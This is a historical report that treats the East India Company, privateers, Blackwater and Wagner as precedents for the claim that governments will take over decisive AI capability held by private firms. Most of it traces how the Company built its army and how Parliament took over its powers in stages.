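# Chartered trading companies and private military contractors as precedents for corporate military power

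## What are these precedents, and why are they raised about AI?

Chartered trading companies, privateers and private military contractors are private bodies that have commanded armed force with a state's permission. They were an ordinary part of war for centuries. In *Mercenaries, Pirates, and Sovereigns*, Thomson (1994) estimates that in the eighteenth century mercenaries made up half of the Prussian army and foreigners made up a third of the French army. By her account, it took until about 1900 for states to gain exclusive control over the decision to use force abroad and exclusive ownership of the means to do so.

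This history now bears on an argument about artificial intelligence. Some people expect AI that could decide a war or overpower a government, and they argue that no government would leave it in the hands of a private firm. If they are right, we would expect past governments to have refused to let private firms keep armies and warships. Governments sometimes did refuse, but in other cases the state tolerated private force for most of two centuries and profited from it.

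The largest of the four kinds of precedent is the company that governed territory. A chartered company was a trading company created by a royal or parliamentary grant, usually with a monopoly over a region or trade. Some also waged war, signed treaties, collected taxes and tried cases, and historians call these company-states. *Outsourcing Empire* (Phillips and Sharman, 2020) describes them as hybrids, run for profit but with sovereign powers written into their charters. The English East India Company, chartered in 1600, used these powers most extensively. *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (Srivastava, 2022) states that by 1800 the company ruled a fifth of the world with a larger military force than England's.

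At sea, the arrangement was smaller and cheaper. A letter of marque was a government commission that allowed a private ship to attack and capture enemy vessels. Both the ship and its operator were called privateers. A prize court then decided whether the capture was lawful and whether the privateer's owners could sell it. In the War of 1812, 515 American privateers took about 1,450 ships, according to the encyclopedia article *Marque and Reprisal, Letters of*.

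The other two cases are recent. A private military contractor is a company that sells armed or military services, and Blackwater, an American firm, sold them to the United States government in Iraq. *War and Privatization* (Feldman, 2011) reports that Blackwater employees fired their weapons on 195 occasions between 2005 and 2007. Their customer was a democracy, with courts and a legislature that could ask questions. Wagner, a Russian company that fought in Ukraine, Syria and several African countries, worked for an undemocratic government that for years denied any connection with it. In June 2023 Wagner's head, Yevgeny Prigozhin, turned on the army's leadership and sent a column of fighters towards Moscow.

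Critics have called the employees of both firms mercenaries. Most contractors fall outside the legal definition, which covers only foreign fighters who are motivated by private gain and meet several other conditions.

All of these look like exceptions to the best-known definition of a state. In *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), the German sociologist Max Weber defined the state as the community that successfully claims the sole right to use physical force within a particular territory. He added that other institutions and individuals have a right to use force only as far as the state permits.

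Weber's definition allows private force that the state has authorized, so a privateer with a government commission fits it, and so does a guard on a government contract. The definition also concerns force within a territory, whereas privateers, Blackwater and Wagner did most of their fighting outside the territory of the state that licensed or hired them, and the Company fought its wars in Asia. Thomson's central point is that states claimed a monopoly of force at home long before they claimed one over the violence their own people carried abroad. Weber's definition alone therefore doesn't show that a state must take over private force. Any argument for that has to rest on what states did and why.

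### Who pays, who owns, who commands, who answers

The phrase "private force" conflates four questions that can have different answers: who pays for the force, who owns it (holds the ships, the weapons and the soldiers' contracts), who commands it (decides when to use it and against whom), and who answers for its acts, in court or to a foreign government that wants compensation.

An American privateer in 1812 was privately owned and paid. Investors bought shares in the ship and split the costs and profits, and the crew earned nothing unless the voyage made money, as the U.S. Naval Institute's *Yes, Privateers Mattered* (2014) describes. Command was mixed, since the government declared the war and named the enemy while the captain chose which ships to chase. A court ruled on each capture, and the government collected customs duties on the proceeds. James Madison had addressed who would answer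 to foreign powers before the Constitution came into force. In *Federalist* No. 44, which the Heritage Foundation quotes in its essay on the letters of marque clause, he defended taking the power to issue these letters away from the individual states. He wrote that uniformity was an advantage in matters involving foreign powers, and that the nation itself would be responsible for what was done.

A navy frigate chasing the same merchant ship would have been fighting the same enemy in the same war, but the state would have owned the frigate and paid its crew.

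Thomson sets out the possibilities by crossing the authority to decide on force with the ownership of it:

| | The state owns the force | Private people own the force |
|---|---|---|
| **The state decides on its use** | A modern standing army | A privateer |
| **Private people decide on its use** | Some nineteenth-century American expeditions, privately mounted, with US Army officers and equipment | A pirate |

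She admits that examples for the bottom left are hard to find. The top right matters most for what follows because it shows that a state can command a private force without owning it, and so may not need to buy or seize it.

The East India Company does not fit a single category. Its early charters delegated powers to it, so at first it resembled a privateer. Srivastava examined the records of 16,740 meetings of its managers and shareholders between 1678 and 1795, and finds that its claim to authority changed as it grew through war. After conquering Bengal in 1757, the Company came to treat its sovereign authority as its own right rather than a privilege delegated by Crown and Parliament. This changed whose permission the Company thought it needed, but involved no transfer of assets, since it already owned its army.

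Feldman's thesis, a work of moral philosophy, draws a similar line between authorizing war and supplying it. Authorizing war means deciding that force will be used and who will provide it, while suppliers such as Blackwater carry out the tasks. His example of private authorization is a 2004 plot by British and South African entrepreneurs to overthrow the ruler of Equatorial Guinea for the country's oil. The plot failed when police at Harare airport arrested its organizer, Simon Mann, and seventy others as they prepared to board a plane loaded with weapons. Feldman thinks that private actors may never authorize war, because they would impose grave risks on people who had no say in the decision. He accepts properly regulated contractors in the ranks, but not as commanders.

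Leander (2004), in *Globalisation and the State Monopoly on the Legitimate use of Force*, agrees that a state can keep the final say over what force is for while private people own and distribute the means. But she worries that the state then gradually loses that final say, because contractors who gather intelligence and go to the front to keep weapons running make decisions that officers used to make. She is convincing about the small decisions. The larger conclusion, that ultimate authority has passed into private hands, needs more support, since the technician who maintains a Patriot missile battery has not chosen the war or the enemy. Still, an outside firm that supplies most of what a commander knows has some influence over what the commander decides, whatever its contract says.

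Until the late nineteenth century, Leander writes, governments used pirates, mercenaries and trading companies when it suited them and disowned them when it did not. Companies fought other companies and other states, sometimes against the policy of their home governments, and drew those governments into conflicts they had not chosen. Rulers eventually began to hold one another accountable for violence that came from their territories. Russia followed the older practice when it spent years denying its ties to Wagner.

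### Absorb, regulate, ban, or carry on

A state can end independent private force in three ways. It can absorb the force into public service, regulate it while leaving it private, or ban it. Alternatively, the state may keep using private force as before, perhaps because it is cheap or deniable, or because the state has nothing of its own to replace it.

The outcomes can follow one another in a single case. Parliament rescued the East India Company from a financial crisis in 1773 in return for more oversight, which it tightened in 1784. The Company stopped trading in 1833 and from then on only administered territory. It gave up the government of India to the British state in 1858 and ceased to exist in 1874. These dates come from Srivastava, and they put eighty-five years between the first serious regulation and the absorption. The record up to 1800 supports calling the Company a success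 for regulation, while the record up to 1860 supports the view that regulation was only a stage on the way to takeover. Anyone who cites the Company as a precedent should therefore say which date they have in mind.

Bans on private force also have limits. European nations abolished privateering in 1856, but the American Constitution still gives Congress the power to grant letters of marque. The Supreme Court has described that power as an inherent feature of sovereignty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Letters of Marque and Reprisal (Part 1)*.

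Of the possible outcomes, the continuation of private military force probably fits worst with the idea of steady progress towards state monopoly. Leander argues that the strict view, that the state should own and distribute the means of force as well as decide on their use, developed in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, became dominant only in the twentieth, and declined after the Cold War. She cites estimates, which she treats as approximate, that the private military industry's annual revenue rose from $55.6 billion in 1990 to $100 billion in 2000.

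The ratio of contractors to soldiers is an even rougher guide. For the 1991 Gulf War, Leander gives one contractor to sixty soldiers and Feldman gives one to twenty-five, a gap that suggests they count contractors differently. Feldman's figures for other wars are one to six in the Revolutionary War, one to five in Vietnam, and more than one contractor per soldier in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Gulf War was a low point, so the later rise looks much larger when measured from it than from the earlier wars.

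Because people use "takeover" loosely, a discussion of absorption needs to distinguish state takeover from nationalization. In this report, state takeover means that a government acquires either ownership or operating control of a firm. Nationalization is a takeover in which the government acquires ownership. A government that leaves the shareholders in place but decides what the firm builds and who may use it has taken over the firm without nationalizing it.

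### The claim about AI, and what a precedent must show

The claim about AI is that no government will, or should, leave decisive AI capability with a private firm. "Decisive" means able to settle a military contest or overpower a government. AI may become that capable, but present systems have not been shown to be. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a widely read version of the claim in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), chiefly as a forecast. He allows that the result could resemble the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing more than literal nationalization.

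A forecast that something will happen requires different evidence from a claim that it should. A long record of takeovers would support the forecast, but it would not show that the takeovers turned out well for anyone.

An argument from precedent needs the old case to resemble the new one in the respect that produced the outcome. It doesn't help that the East India Company and an AI developer are both rich and well connected. If Parliament stepped in because the Company taxed millions of people in Bengal and then ran out of money, the precedent would be relevant to firms that govern or need a rescue. It would not apply to an AI developer that did neither, however powerful its systems were. If Parliament stepped in because the Company had begun to claim authority in its own right, the lesson would be different.

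The choice of cases also has to be fair. Blackwater was one of more than three hundred private security firms that worked in Iraq, and it is famous because of what went wrong. Generalizing from Blackwater and Wagner to all private force means relying on a sample of scandals. A list of only those firms that governments left alone would be biased the other way, because it would make government takeovers look unusual.

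Even a fair list of precedents may contain less evidence than its length suggests. Thomson does not treat mercenaries, privateers and trading companies as wholly independent cases, and regards the end of private violence across borders as a single event. Mostly the same governments were involved each time, and they dealt with one another constantly, so the disappearance of all three practices in the same era does not confirm a rule three separate times.

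Finally, the cause has to be known, and scholars disagree about why these practices ended. Thomson concludes that each ended through its own set of circumstances, and that their general disappearance was an unintended result of largely unrelated dealings between states. If she is right, the forecast about AI loses much of its historical support, because a series of accidents gives no reason to expect another. A defender of the forecast could reply that when different circumstances lead to the same outcome, there is probably a common cause. That is a reasonable suspicion, but the defender then has to identify the cause and find it in each case. Thomson's own candidate is pressure from other governments, not demands from society at home. On her account, a state acts against a private force when that force causes the state trouble abroad, and may tolerate a very strong one that does not.

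## How did the East India Company acquire an army of its own?

The East India Company had a legal right to an army almost a century before it had a sizeable one, because it lacked the money. Profits from trade paid for ships and a small number of guards. The Company could afford much more only once it began drawing on the taxes of Bengal in the late 1750s.

### The charters

Elizabeth I's charter of 1600 let the Company make laws, punish offenders and license others to trade with the East Indies. The Company's right to wage war is less clear. Srivastava reads the charter as permission to wage war using the Crown's ships. According to an editor's note to the text of the *Charter of the East India Company*, the Company lacked the explicit powers of war and diplomacy that its Dutch rival had. On either reading, the charter did not give the Company a right to raise its own soldiers.

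In 1661 Charles II gave the Company the right to send out warships, men and ammunition "for security and defense", choose the commanders, and make peace with non-Christian rulers. It could also lawfully make war on them, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare. Presumably the King excluded Christian rulers because he didn't want a trading company to start a war between England and another European power.

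In 1669 Charles II gave the Company Bombay, which Portugal had given him as part of his wife's dowry. The grant included "Sovereignty" over the port and island, a word no earlier charter had used. The Company gained the right to mint money in 1677. A charter in 1683 confirmed that it could keep fleets and armies, though the Crown had the final say over their use. ThisDay's *Charter of 1683* adds that the charter allowed the Company to impose martial law.

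In 1683 and 1684 a court had to decide where these powers came from, in a case between the Company and Thomas Sandys, a merchant who had tried to sail to Asia without its licence. The Company argued that it, not the Crown, maintained the forts and soldiers that made the trade possible. The judges found for the Company, but on the ground that the King alone controlled this trade, as he alone controlled war and peace, and that the Company acted on his authority.

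In India the Company also needed the Mughal emperor's permission, and it was too weak to operate without it. *The hybrid military establishment of the East India Company in South Asia* (Roy, 2011) describes the seventeenth-century Company as a minor power that repeatedly lost its battles. It fought the Mughals between 1688 and 1690, then went on trading under their authority. Linda Colley, reviewing Phillips and Sharman's book in the London Review of Books, writes that before 1750 the Company rarely had more than a thousand troops, and that local rulers generally refused to let it build fortifications.

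In 1689 the Company's directors in London wrote to Bombay that revenue must concern their officials as much as trade did, because it would "make us a nation in India". The letter counts against the old view that the Company became a ruler by accident. But it isn't evidence that the directors planned to conquer Bengal, which the Company lacked the means to do for another two generations.

### Plassey and the diwani

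The Company's forces first grew substantially because of a war with the French. Until the 1740s, according to the National Army Museum's *Armies of the East India Company*, they amounted to a few guards at its trading posts, which it called "factories". Then the French captured Madras. In response, according to Weapons and Warfare's *British Sepoys*, officials at the one remaining post on that coast raised 2,000 watchmen, Bombay sent soldiers, and the directors appointed an experienced British infantry officer, Stringer Lawrence, to command all their forces in India. The first regiment of the regular British Army arrived in the 1750s.

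The Company had most to lose in Bengal, which supplied 70 percent of its trade by the late 1720s. In 1756 the nawab, Siraj ud-Daulah, who ruled Bengal under the nominal authority of the Mughals, attacked the Company's fort at Calcutta. Robert Clive recaptured the city in January 1757 and defeated the nawab at Plassey in June. Fewer than twenty Englishmen died in the battle, according to History Today's *Aurangzeb versus the East India Company*.

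After Plassey, the Company put a friendly nawab, Mir Jafar, on the throne of Bengal instead of governing it directly, and expected his revenues to cover its costs. Weapons and Warfare's *La Bataille de Wandiwash 1760* describes how this arrangement failed. Mir Jafar's eastern districts did not yield enough to pay the British troops, so in August 1760 the Company's officials in Calcutta persuaded him to retire in favour of his son-in-law, Mir Kasim. The new nawab assigned the Company the taxes of more districts, and in return it provided troops to defend what he had left. When he later disputed the Company's claim to trade inland without paying tolls, the British sent those troops to arrest him. The attempt failed, and in 1763 the Company declared war.

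After the war, the Company no longer let friendly nawabs hold real power. According to the National Army Museum, about 7,000 Company troops beat an army of nearly 40,000 at Buxar in 1764. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the Company the diwani, the right to collect Bengal's land revenue and other taxes. According to Srivastava, the Company could now tax 10 million people, twice the population of England.

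Because the Mughal emperor, not the Crown, had granted the diwani, the Company had some basis for claiming Bengal's revenue as its own, though the British government later disputed this.

### How taxes paid for troops and troops won taxes

The events in Bengal followed a sequence that the Company was to repeat elsewhere:

1. The Company raised soldiers to protect its trade, and paid them from trading profits or loans.
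2. An Indian ruler lost a war to those soldiers, or wanted to hire them, and gave up the taxes of some districts.
3. The taxes paid for more soldiers than trade could have supported.
4. The larger army defended the new districts, and was available for the next war.

Clive understood this at the time. In 1765 he wrote, "We must indeed become the Nabobs ourselves in Fact, if not in Name," and in the same letter he asked for the Company's three European regiments to be increased to a thousand men each. He presented this as the only way to secure riches and stability.

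Four years later, Clive told Parliament that the Company received between five and six million pounds a year and had an army of fifty thousand men. That works out at £100 to £120 of revenue for each soldier. Clive had made his name and fortune in Bengal and had every reason to make it sound rich, so his figures are best treated as claims. They also don't show how much of that revenue was spent on the army.

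The Company's later trouble paying the government suggests that little of Bengal's revenue was left over. In 1767 it had agreed to pay £400,000 a year in return for the state making no claim on that revenue. This was 7 or 8 percent of the income Clive described, yet within three years the Company could not pay it. Srivastava attributes the crisis to corruption, wars and the loss of American tea sales to Dutch smugglers. The Company then needed £1.5 million from Parliament, which was at least a quarter of a year's revenue by Clive's figures.

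A conquest paid for itself only if the new taxes exceeded the cost of garrisoning the district plus the interest on any money the Company had borrowed to fight for it. The taxes depended on harvests and honest collectors, but the soldiers expected their pay every month. When taxes fell short, the Company could cut the army and risk losing the territory, or look for more territory to tax. The National Army Museum lists the need for revenue among the motives for the Company's later wars, alongside personal ambition, commerce and security.

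By the 1820s taxation had replaced trade as the Company's main business in India. *Between Mars and Mammon* (Peers, 1995), a study of the army between 1819 and 1835, cites parliamentary evidence that the Company's direct trade with India lost between £150,000 and £500,000 a year in the second half of the 1820s. The China trade made about £1 million a year. Since the India trade was losing money, it could not have paid for the army.

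Peers set out to explain why the Company did not behave in India as he expected a commercial organization to. He argues that officials there believed British rule rested on force and could collapse at any time, so they put the army's demands first in peacetime as well as in war. He uses this to explain the war in Burma from 1824 to 1826, which at first sight was neither strategically vital nor economically desirable. If he is right, the cycle of taxes and troops describes the Company's rise better than its later wars. Conquest had once paid for the army, but by the time of those later wars the army would have had first claim on the revenue whether or not its conquests were valuable.

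### Three armies, and the regiments on hire

The Company divided its Indian territory into three presidencies, Bengal, Madras and Bombay, each under its own governor. Each presidency raised its own army under its own commander-in-chief, as the South African Military History Society notes. The Bengal army was the most important. Merging the three would have saved money, but the British kept them apart so that if one mutinied, they could use the others against it. In 1857 most of the Indian regiments of the Bengal army mutinied, but those of Madras and Bombay did not.

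Most of the soldiers were Indians, whom the British called sepoys, serving under European officers. They volunteered for the good pay, pensions, land grants and social standing. In Bengal the army preferred high-caste men. Peers reproduces the records of 2,428 recruits to one Bengal infantry regiment in the 1820s. Two-thirds were Brahmins or Rajputs, and three-fifths came from Awadh, a neighbouring kingdom that the Company did not yet govern, so the Company was recruiting well beyond the population it taxed.

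Historians disagree about why these men won so often. The National Army Museum credits superior European training and weapons. Peers thinks recent research has largely discredited the weapons explanation, because the British had no decided technical advantage until the middle of the nineteenth century, when most of the conquests were over. Roy argues that the Company combined British military methods with Indian ones and depended on Indian manpower, animals and money. The three accounts overlap on training. Peers and Roy are more persuasive on weapons, because Indian states could buy muskets and cannon too. Those states found it harder to pay an army regularly, which the Company did with Bengal's taxes.

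The sepoys served alongside a smaller number of European soldiers, most of whom belonged to the Crown. In the period Peers covers, India had about twenty-four regiments of European infantry, six of them the Company's and eighteen the King's. The King also had two regiments of heavy cavalry there. The Crown lent its units to the Company, which usually paid for them. World History Encyclopedia's *The Armies of the East India Company* gives their normal tour of duty as twenty years, which made them almost a permanent part of the garrison.

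The arrangement gave the state a good deal of influence over an army it did not own. A King's officer outranked a Company officer of the same grade. King's officers held nearly all the important field commands, and Company officers rarely became commander-in-chief. In return, Company officers had the best-paid jobs away from the regiments. A captain on regimental duty in Bengal earned 411 rupees a month, while one who commanded troops for the ruler of Hyderabad, an Indian ally, earned 2,750.

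Many officers took such jobs, or went to work in the Company's administration. In 1820 only 35 percent of the Bengal army's officers were with their regiments. Some of the others were on leave, but most were doing other work while their regiments kept paying their basic salaries. The Company was in effect paying for part of its government from the military budget, so its military spending overstates what it spent on fighting.

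### How large was the army?

Popular accounts put the army at anything from 200,000 to 260,000 men, often without a date. The encyclopedia article *Indian Army* gives separate figures for the three presidencies in 1763 and 1805, and Peers gives figures for the 1820s and 1830s. Added up and set beside Clive's claim, they show how quickly the force grew:

| Date | Soldiers | Source and basis |
|---|---|---|
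| Before 1750 | Rarely more than 1,000 | Colley |
| 1763 | 18,230 | *Indian Army*; three presidency armies |
| 1769 | 50,000 | Clive's claim to Parliament |
| 1805 | 154,500 | *Indian Army*; three presidency armies |
| 1822 | 245,240 | Peers; 216,175 sepoys and 29,065 Europeans |
| 1828 | Just over 250,000 | Peers; sepoys and Europeans |
| 1833 | 223,476 | Peers; 187,067 sepoys and 36,409 Europeans |

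The best figure for the army near its height is therefore about 250,000, in the 1820s. Colley gives the same figure for 1815, which is possible but would mean the army grew by 60 percent in the ten years after 1805. A textbook from NIOS, India's open school, gives the lower popular figure of about 200,000 for 1824. Peers's count for 1822 makes that look too low, unless the textbook left out some categories of soldier.

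Peers's totals include the King's regiments, which were at the Company's disposal but did not belong to it. The Company's own army in 1822 therefore numbered between 216,000, the sepoys alone, and 245,000, the full total.

The claim that this was twice the size of the British army is harder to defend. The King's regiments in India were part of the British army, so including them in the Company's total counts them on both sides. The comparison also depends on the year, because Britain kept a very large army until Napoleon's defeat in 1815 and a much smaller one afterwards. Peers says only that the army in India was one of the largest in existence. Srivastava's claim that the Company had a larger force than England by 1800 also needs care, since the three armies had reached only about 155,000 five years later and Britain was at war with France for most of those five years.

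### Ten months for an answer

Letters between Calcutta and London took about five months each way, so a governor who asked for permission to fight would have waited ten months for a reply. Srivastava points out that a major war could begin and end in that time. In practice, the governor and council of a presidency decided on war and peace and told the directors afterwards. The officials who replaced Mir Jafar in 1760 and went to war with Mir Kasim in 1763 were all in Bengal.

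In 1769 even the Crown had to ask for the commander of a royal ship bound for India to have a vote on these councils. The directors let him take part in decisions to declare war or make peace only when the King's own forces were involved.

The directors could not control decisions, so they tried to control who made them. When Parliament began to regulate the Company in the 1770s, they fought harder for the right to appoint their own people in India than for almost anything else. But appointing a man gave them little control over him once he had sailed. In August 1782 the directors agreed to remove Warren Hastings, the governor-general. They reversed the decision in October, before a letter announcing it could have reached him, because he was doing well in a war against the Marathas, the Company's main rivals in western India.

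Instructions that did arrive were open to interpretation. The directors had told their officials to stay out of disputes between the "Country Powers", meaning the Indian states. In June 1784 Hastings wanted to intervene in a conflict at Delhi involving the Mughal emperor. He argued to the directors that the instruction did not apply, because a "power" had to have some permanence and the emperor's authority was a bubble that might burst at any moment.

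The directors also used money to control the army, and this worked rather better. Lord William Bentinck, governor-general from 1828, wanted to cut the army to 160,000 men and raise the proportion of Europeans from one in ten to one in four. European soldiers cost far more than sepoys, and the directors refused to pay for them. The directors could thus block an expensive reform that officials in India had proposed in advance. They had much less power over a war, because by the time they heard of one, the troops were already in the field and had to be paid.

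The Company's men in India so often chose war after 1765 because they had a large army, the taxes to maintain it, and personal reasons to use it. Officers went to India largely to make money, and a successful campaign could bring prize money and promotion to well-paid posts. Distance from London explains why these decisions were made in India, but not why they favored war, since Calcutta was just as far away in 1700, when the Company's men in Bengal conquered no territory.

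## How did Britain take the Company's army and territory?

Britain took the Company's powers in stages between 1767 and 1858. By the time the government took the army and territory outright in 1858, it had held final authority over the Company's policy in India for seventy-four years. The stages below follow *The Government of India* (Ilbert, 1922), a legal history by a former member of the governor-general's council.

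| Year | What the state gained | What the Company kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1767 | £400,000 a year | Bengal's revenue, for a fixed term |
| 1773 | Access to accounts and letters, the choice of the first governor-general and his council, a Crown court in Calcutta | Later appointments, the army, the trade monopoly |
| 1784 | The final say on civil and military policy | Most appointments, the army, the trade monopoly |
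| 1813 | A formal statement that the Crown was sovereign in India | The army, the China trade and the tea trade |
| 1833 | The territory itself, which the Company now held in trust | The army, daily government, a guaranteed dividend |
| 1858 | The territory, the army, the staff and nearly all other property | Its own capital stock and the dividend |

The Company then existed mainly on paper until its dissolution in 1874.

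### The annual payment and the rescue loan

After the Company won the right to tax Bengal in 1765, its shareholders expected to get rich. They raised their dividend from 6 percent to 10 percent in 1766 and to 12.5 percent in 1767. Parliament limited the dividend to 10 percent that same year. The Company also agreed to pay the government £400,000 a year to keep its territory and revenues, but the agreement covered only two years. In 1769 Parliament extended it for another five.

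The directors maintained that the public had no right to share in Bengal's taxes. But the Company's payment was for a fixed term, which made it look a lot like rent. By letting the Company keep Bengal until 1769, Parliament implied that it could decide otherwise after that.

The Company owed more than £6 million, according to a passage Ilbert quotes from the historian W. E. H. Lecky, although both sides had assumed that it was making enormous profits. It was also paying about £1 million a year to the Mughal emperor, the nawab and other Indian rulers, and supporting an army of about 30,000, well below the 50,000 that Clive claimed. In 1769 Hyder Ali, the ruler of Mysore, defeated the Company in southern India and dictated the peace. A famine in 1770 killed more than a third of the people of Bengal. The directors kept declaring dividends of 12 percent or more until July 1772, when they admitted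 that they were £1,293,000 short of what they had to pay in the next three months.

The prime minister, Lord North, used the rescue to impose conditions. Parliament lent the Company £1.4 million at 4 percent and suspended the annual payment. Until the Company repaid the loan, it could pay shareholders a dividend of no more than 6 percent, and it had to show its accounts to the Treasury every six months.

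In the Regulating Act, passed alongside the loan, Parliament named Warren Hastings governor-general, with a council of four, for five years. During that term only the king could remove them, and only if the directors asked. The governments of Madras and Bombay could no longer start a war or sign a treaty without Calcutta's consent, except in an emergency or on special orders from London. The directors had to send a minister copies of any letters about civil or military affairs within fourteen days of receiving them.

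The names Ilbert gives suggest that the Company lacked a majority on the new council, although Srivastava writes that it had one. Three of the four councillors came out from England and usually voted against Hastings, and they could overrule him until one of them died in 1776. For about two years, men chosen by Parliament could outvote the Company's most senior official in India, while the Company still owned and paid for the army.

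Parliament avoided deciding who owned Bengal. In May 1773 the House of Commons passed two resolutions, moved by General John Burgoyne, that everything won by force or treaty belonged to the state and that nobody could lawfully keep it for private use. North did not write this into the Act, so Company officials in Bengal could go on claiming to act for the Mughal emperor when British law obstructed them. When the sheriff of the new Crown court tried to serve a writ on a Bengal landholder, the council sent a company of sepoys to drive him and his officers off. The authorities in London did not disapprove, and in 1781 Parliament settled most of the quarrel between the court and the council in the council's favour.

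### How the Company resisted

The directors fought the 1773 legislation as an attack on their property. They petitioned Parliament to protect "those sacred rights" the Company had enjoyed. They threatened to refuse the loan, and warned that the bill would "annihilate at once the powers of the East India Company" and hand them to the Crown. Srivastava credits the Company's connections in Parliament with softening the outcome. North also had reason to hold back, because the trade monopoly was the main way Indian wealth reached Britain.

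The Commons called for the recall of Hastings, who commanded the Company's forces, and the Company's directors agreed. In 1782 the shareholders kept him in office anyway, and Parliament found that it could not remove him.

Charles James Fox, a minister in the coalition government of 1783, proposed to replace the directors and the shareholders' meeting with seven commissioners named by Parliament. They would have controlled the Company's territory, revenue and trade, and could have hired or dismissed anyone in its service. The directors protested that Parliament was seizing their property while leaving them to bear the risk. Fox's bill passed the Commons by large majorities but failed in the Lords after George III intervened against it. The king then dismissed the government.

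William Pitt, the Company's ally, led the opposition to Fox's bill. His chief objection was that it would give Fox and his friends every well-paid job in India. When Pitt became prime minister, he took much the same powers over policy but left most of the jobs with the Company.

Under Pitt's India Act of 1784, a Board of Control of six commissioners supervised the Company's civil and military government. The Board could read all the Company's papers, rewrite the directors' letters to India, and send its own orders if the directors delayed. It could also send secret orders through a committee of no more than three directors, who kept the orders from the other directors. The Crown could recall any Company official in India. The shareholders, who had kept Hastings in office, lost the power to overturn decisions the Board had approved.

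In Thomson's terms, the Company's army now resembled a privateer, because command had passed to the government without any purchase or seizure.

The government did not use this authority to stop the Company's wars. In the 1784 Act, Parliament called conquest in India "repugnant to the wish, the honour, and policy of this nation". It barred the governor-general from starting a war without permission from the directors or their secret committee, unless an enemy had attacked or was preparing to. Because he was five months away by ship, the governor-general could largely decide for himself when that exception applied. Hastings had already found a way round an order to stay out of Indian rulers' disputes, and the exception gave later governors-general a broader excuse. The Company fought Mysore twice more before 1800. Lord Wellesley, governor-general from 1798 to 1805, annexed so much territory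 that he put the Company in financial difficulty again.

The directors resisted more successfully over money. In 1788 the Board sent four royal regiments to India and charged their cost to the Company. The directors replied that under an Act of 1781 they had to pay only for troops they had asked for. During the dispute Pitt told the Commons that the whole army in India ought to belong to the king. He got a law passed confirming the Board's power, but had to accept a limit on the number of royal troops the Company paid for. From 1799 the Crown also recruited the Company's European soldiers and transferred them to the Company at an agreed price per head.

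### Burke's case against Hastings

Edmund Burke, a member of Parliament, defended the Company's chartered privileges in the 1760s but had become its leading critic by the 1780s. When Hastings came home in June 1785, the directors thanked him unanimously. The following year Burke persuaded the Commons to impeach Hastings, which meant prosecuting him before the House of Lords. The trial, for which tickets sold for as much as £50, opened in February 1788 and lasted seven years.

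One dispute concerned Benares, whose raja Hastings had imprisoned. Hastings argued that a neighbouring Indian ruler had ceded sovereignty over Benares to the Company, so its rights there came from Mughal law and custom rather than an Act of Parliament. If he was right, he could hardly have broken British law by exercising those rights.

Burke replied that the Company was "a subordinate sovereign power". It ruled the people under it but answered to the British state, which had entrusted it with power. Parliament had never granted anyone absolute authority, and Burke thought no government could, because the holder would no longer have to answer to the government. He called Hastings's claim "a monster that never existed except in the wild imagination of some theorist". He added that the Mughal emperor could not have granted absolute authority either, since the same law of nations applied in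 Asia as in Europe.

Burke was persuasive on accountability, because a British official who used British troops could not reasonably expect to escape scrutiny in Britain. He was less convincing about where the Company's powers came from. The Mughal emperor had granted it the right to collect Bengal's taxes, and Parliament had accepted a share of the money.

The Lords acquitted Hastings in 1795. Burke had expected this because of the Company's connections in Parliament and the corruption he saw around it. The prosecution still forced a former governor-general to account in London for his conduct in India, but it had little immediate effect on the law. Parliament had created the Board of Control four years before the trial began, and in 1793, during the trial, it renewed the Company's privileges for twenty years without any important change.

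### What the Company's meetings reveal

Mismanagement and debt are the usual explanations for Parliament's intervention. Srivastava argues that Parliament also intervened because the Company had begun to claim sovereignty as its own right, which politicians could not accept from a body based in London. Her evidence is the minutes of the Company's meetings up to 1795, which the British Library had only recently allowed researchers to photograph.

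She counted how often the Company's sovereignty came up as an agenda item. The directors seldom used the word "sovereignty", so she also looked for claims about the Company's "rights". Between 1750 and 1775, these discussions increased around peace agreements with the French and Dutch and after the grant of Bengal's taxes. They peaked in 1773. She thinks this was because wars ended in negotiations that forced the Company to state what it was entitled to.

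Srivastava also compared the wording of petitions. In 1698, when Parliament was considering a rival company, the directors defended their "rights, privileges, and inheritances", but in the 1770s they spoke only of rights. A privilege is granted by the Crown or Parliament, which might withdraw it, so she treats the omission as evidence that the directors had stopped thinking of their powers as a grant.

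The wording did change, but this may mean less than she suggests. In the same dispute the directors also appealed to their charter, the law of the land and "the public faith of the Nation". A company that expected to lose valuable powers would probably have used the strongest legal language available, whatever its directors privately believed. The peak in 1773 is also ambiguous because the Regulating Act passed that year, so some of the talk about rights must have been a response to regulation rather than a cause of it.

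The directors' minutes also have gaps. They stop sixty-three years before the takeover, and they omit the Commons vote to impeach Hastings, one of the most important political events in the Company's history. They do not record what was said outside the meetings, and they are poor evidence of why ministers acted.

Politicians' statements support Srivastava's argument better. Lord Chatham argued in the 1760s that Bengal legally belonged to the Crown. Burgoyne said the same of all conquests in his resolutions, and Burke spent much of the Hastings trial attacking the idea that the Company's power was its own. These men objected to the Company's claim to power in its own right as well as to the way it governed.

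Still, the claim explains what Parliament debated better than when it acted. Parliament took its first substantial powers in 1773 because the Company had run out of money and needed a loan. The Company had repaid that loan by 1778, so debt alone cannot explain why Parliament went much further in 1784. By then two parliamentary committees had condemned the Company's government of India, and the shareholders had kept Hastings in office against the wishes of the Commons. The Hastings episode supports both explanations, because it was both a failure of control and a dispute over who had the right to command.

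Ilbert puts most weight on money. He writes that when a chartered company governs territory on a large scale, the government soon has to accept financial responsibility for it and then takes direct control. This fits 1773 well, although for the next eighty-five years the government's "control" meant supervision. His explanation would need to be tested on other companies before it could be treated as a general rule.

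### From trader to trustee

Wellesley's conquests had left the Company in need of financial relief again, and Parliament began a long inquiry in 1808. Napoleon had closed European ports to British merchants, who wanted to trade with India instead. The Company argued that it could not govern without the profits of its monopoly, but nobody could tell from its muddled accounts whether the India trade was profitable.

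The Company warned that an influx of Europeans would mistreat Indians and provoke them to resist, and Hastings gave evidence to the Commons on this point. In 1813 Parliament opened the India trade to other British merchants but let the Company keep its monopoly of tea and the China trade. The new Act also referred to the "undoubted sovereignty" of the Crown over the Company's territory. North had avoided the question of sovereignty forty years earlier, but it caused little trouble in 1813.

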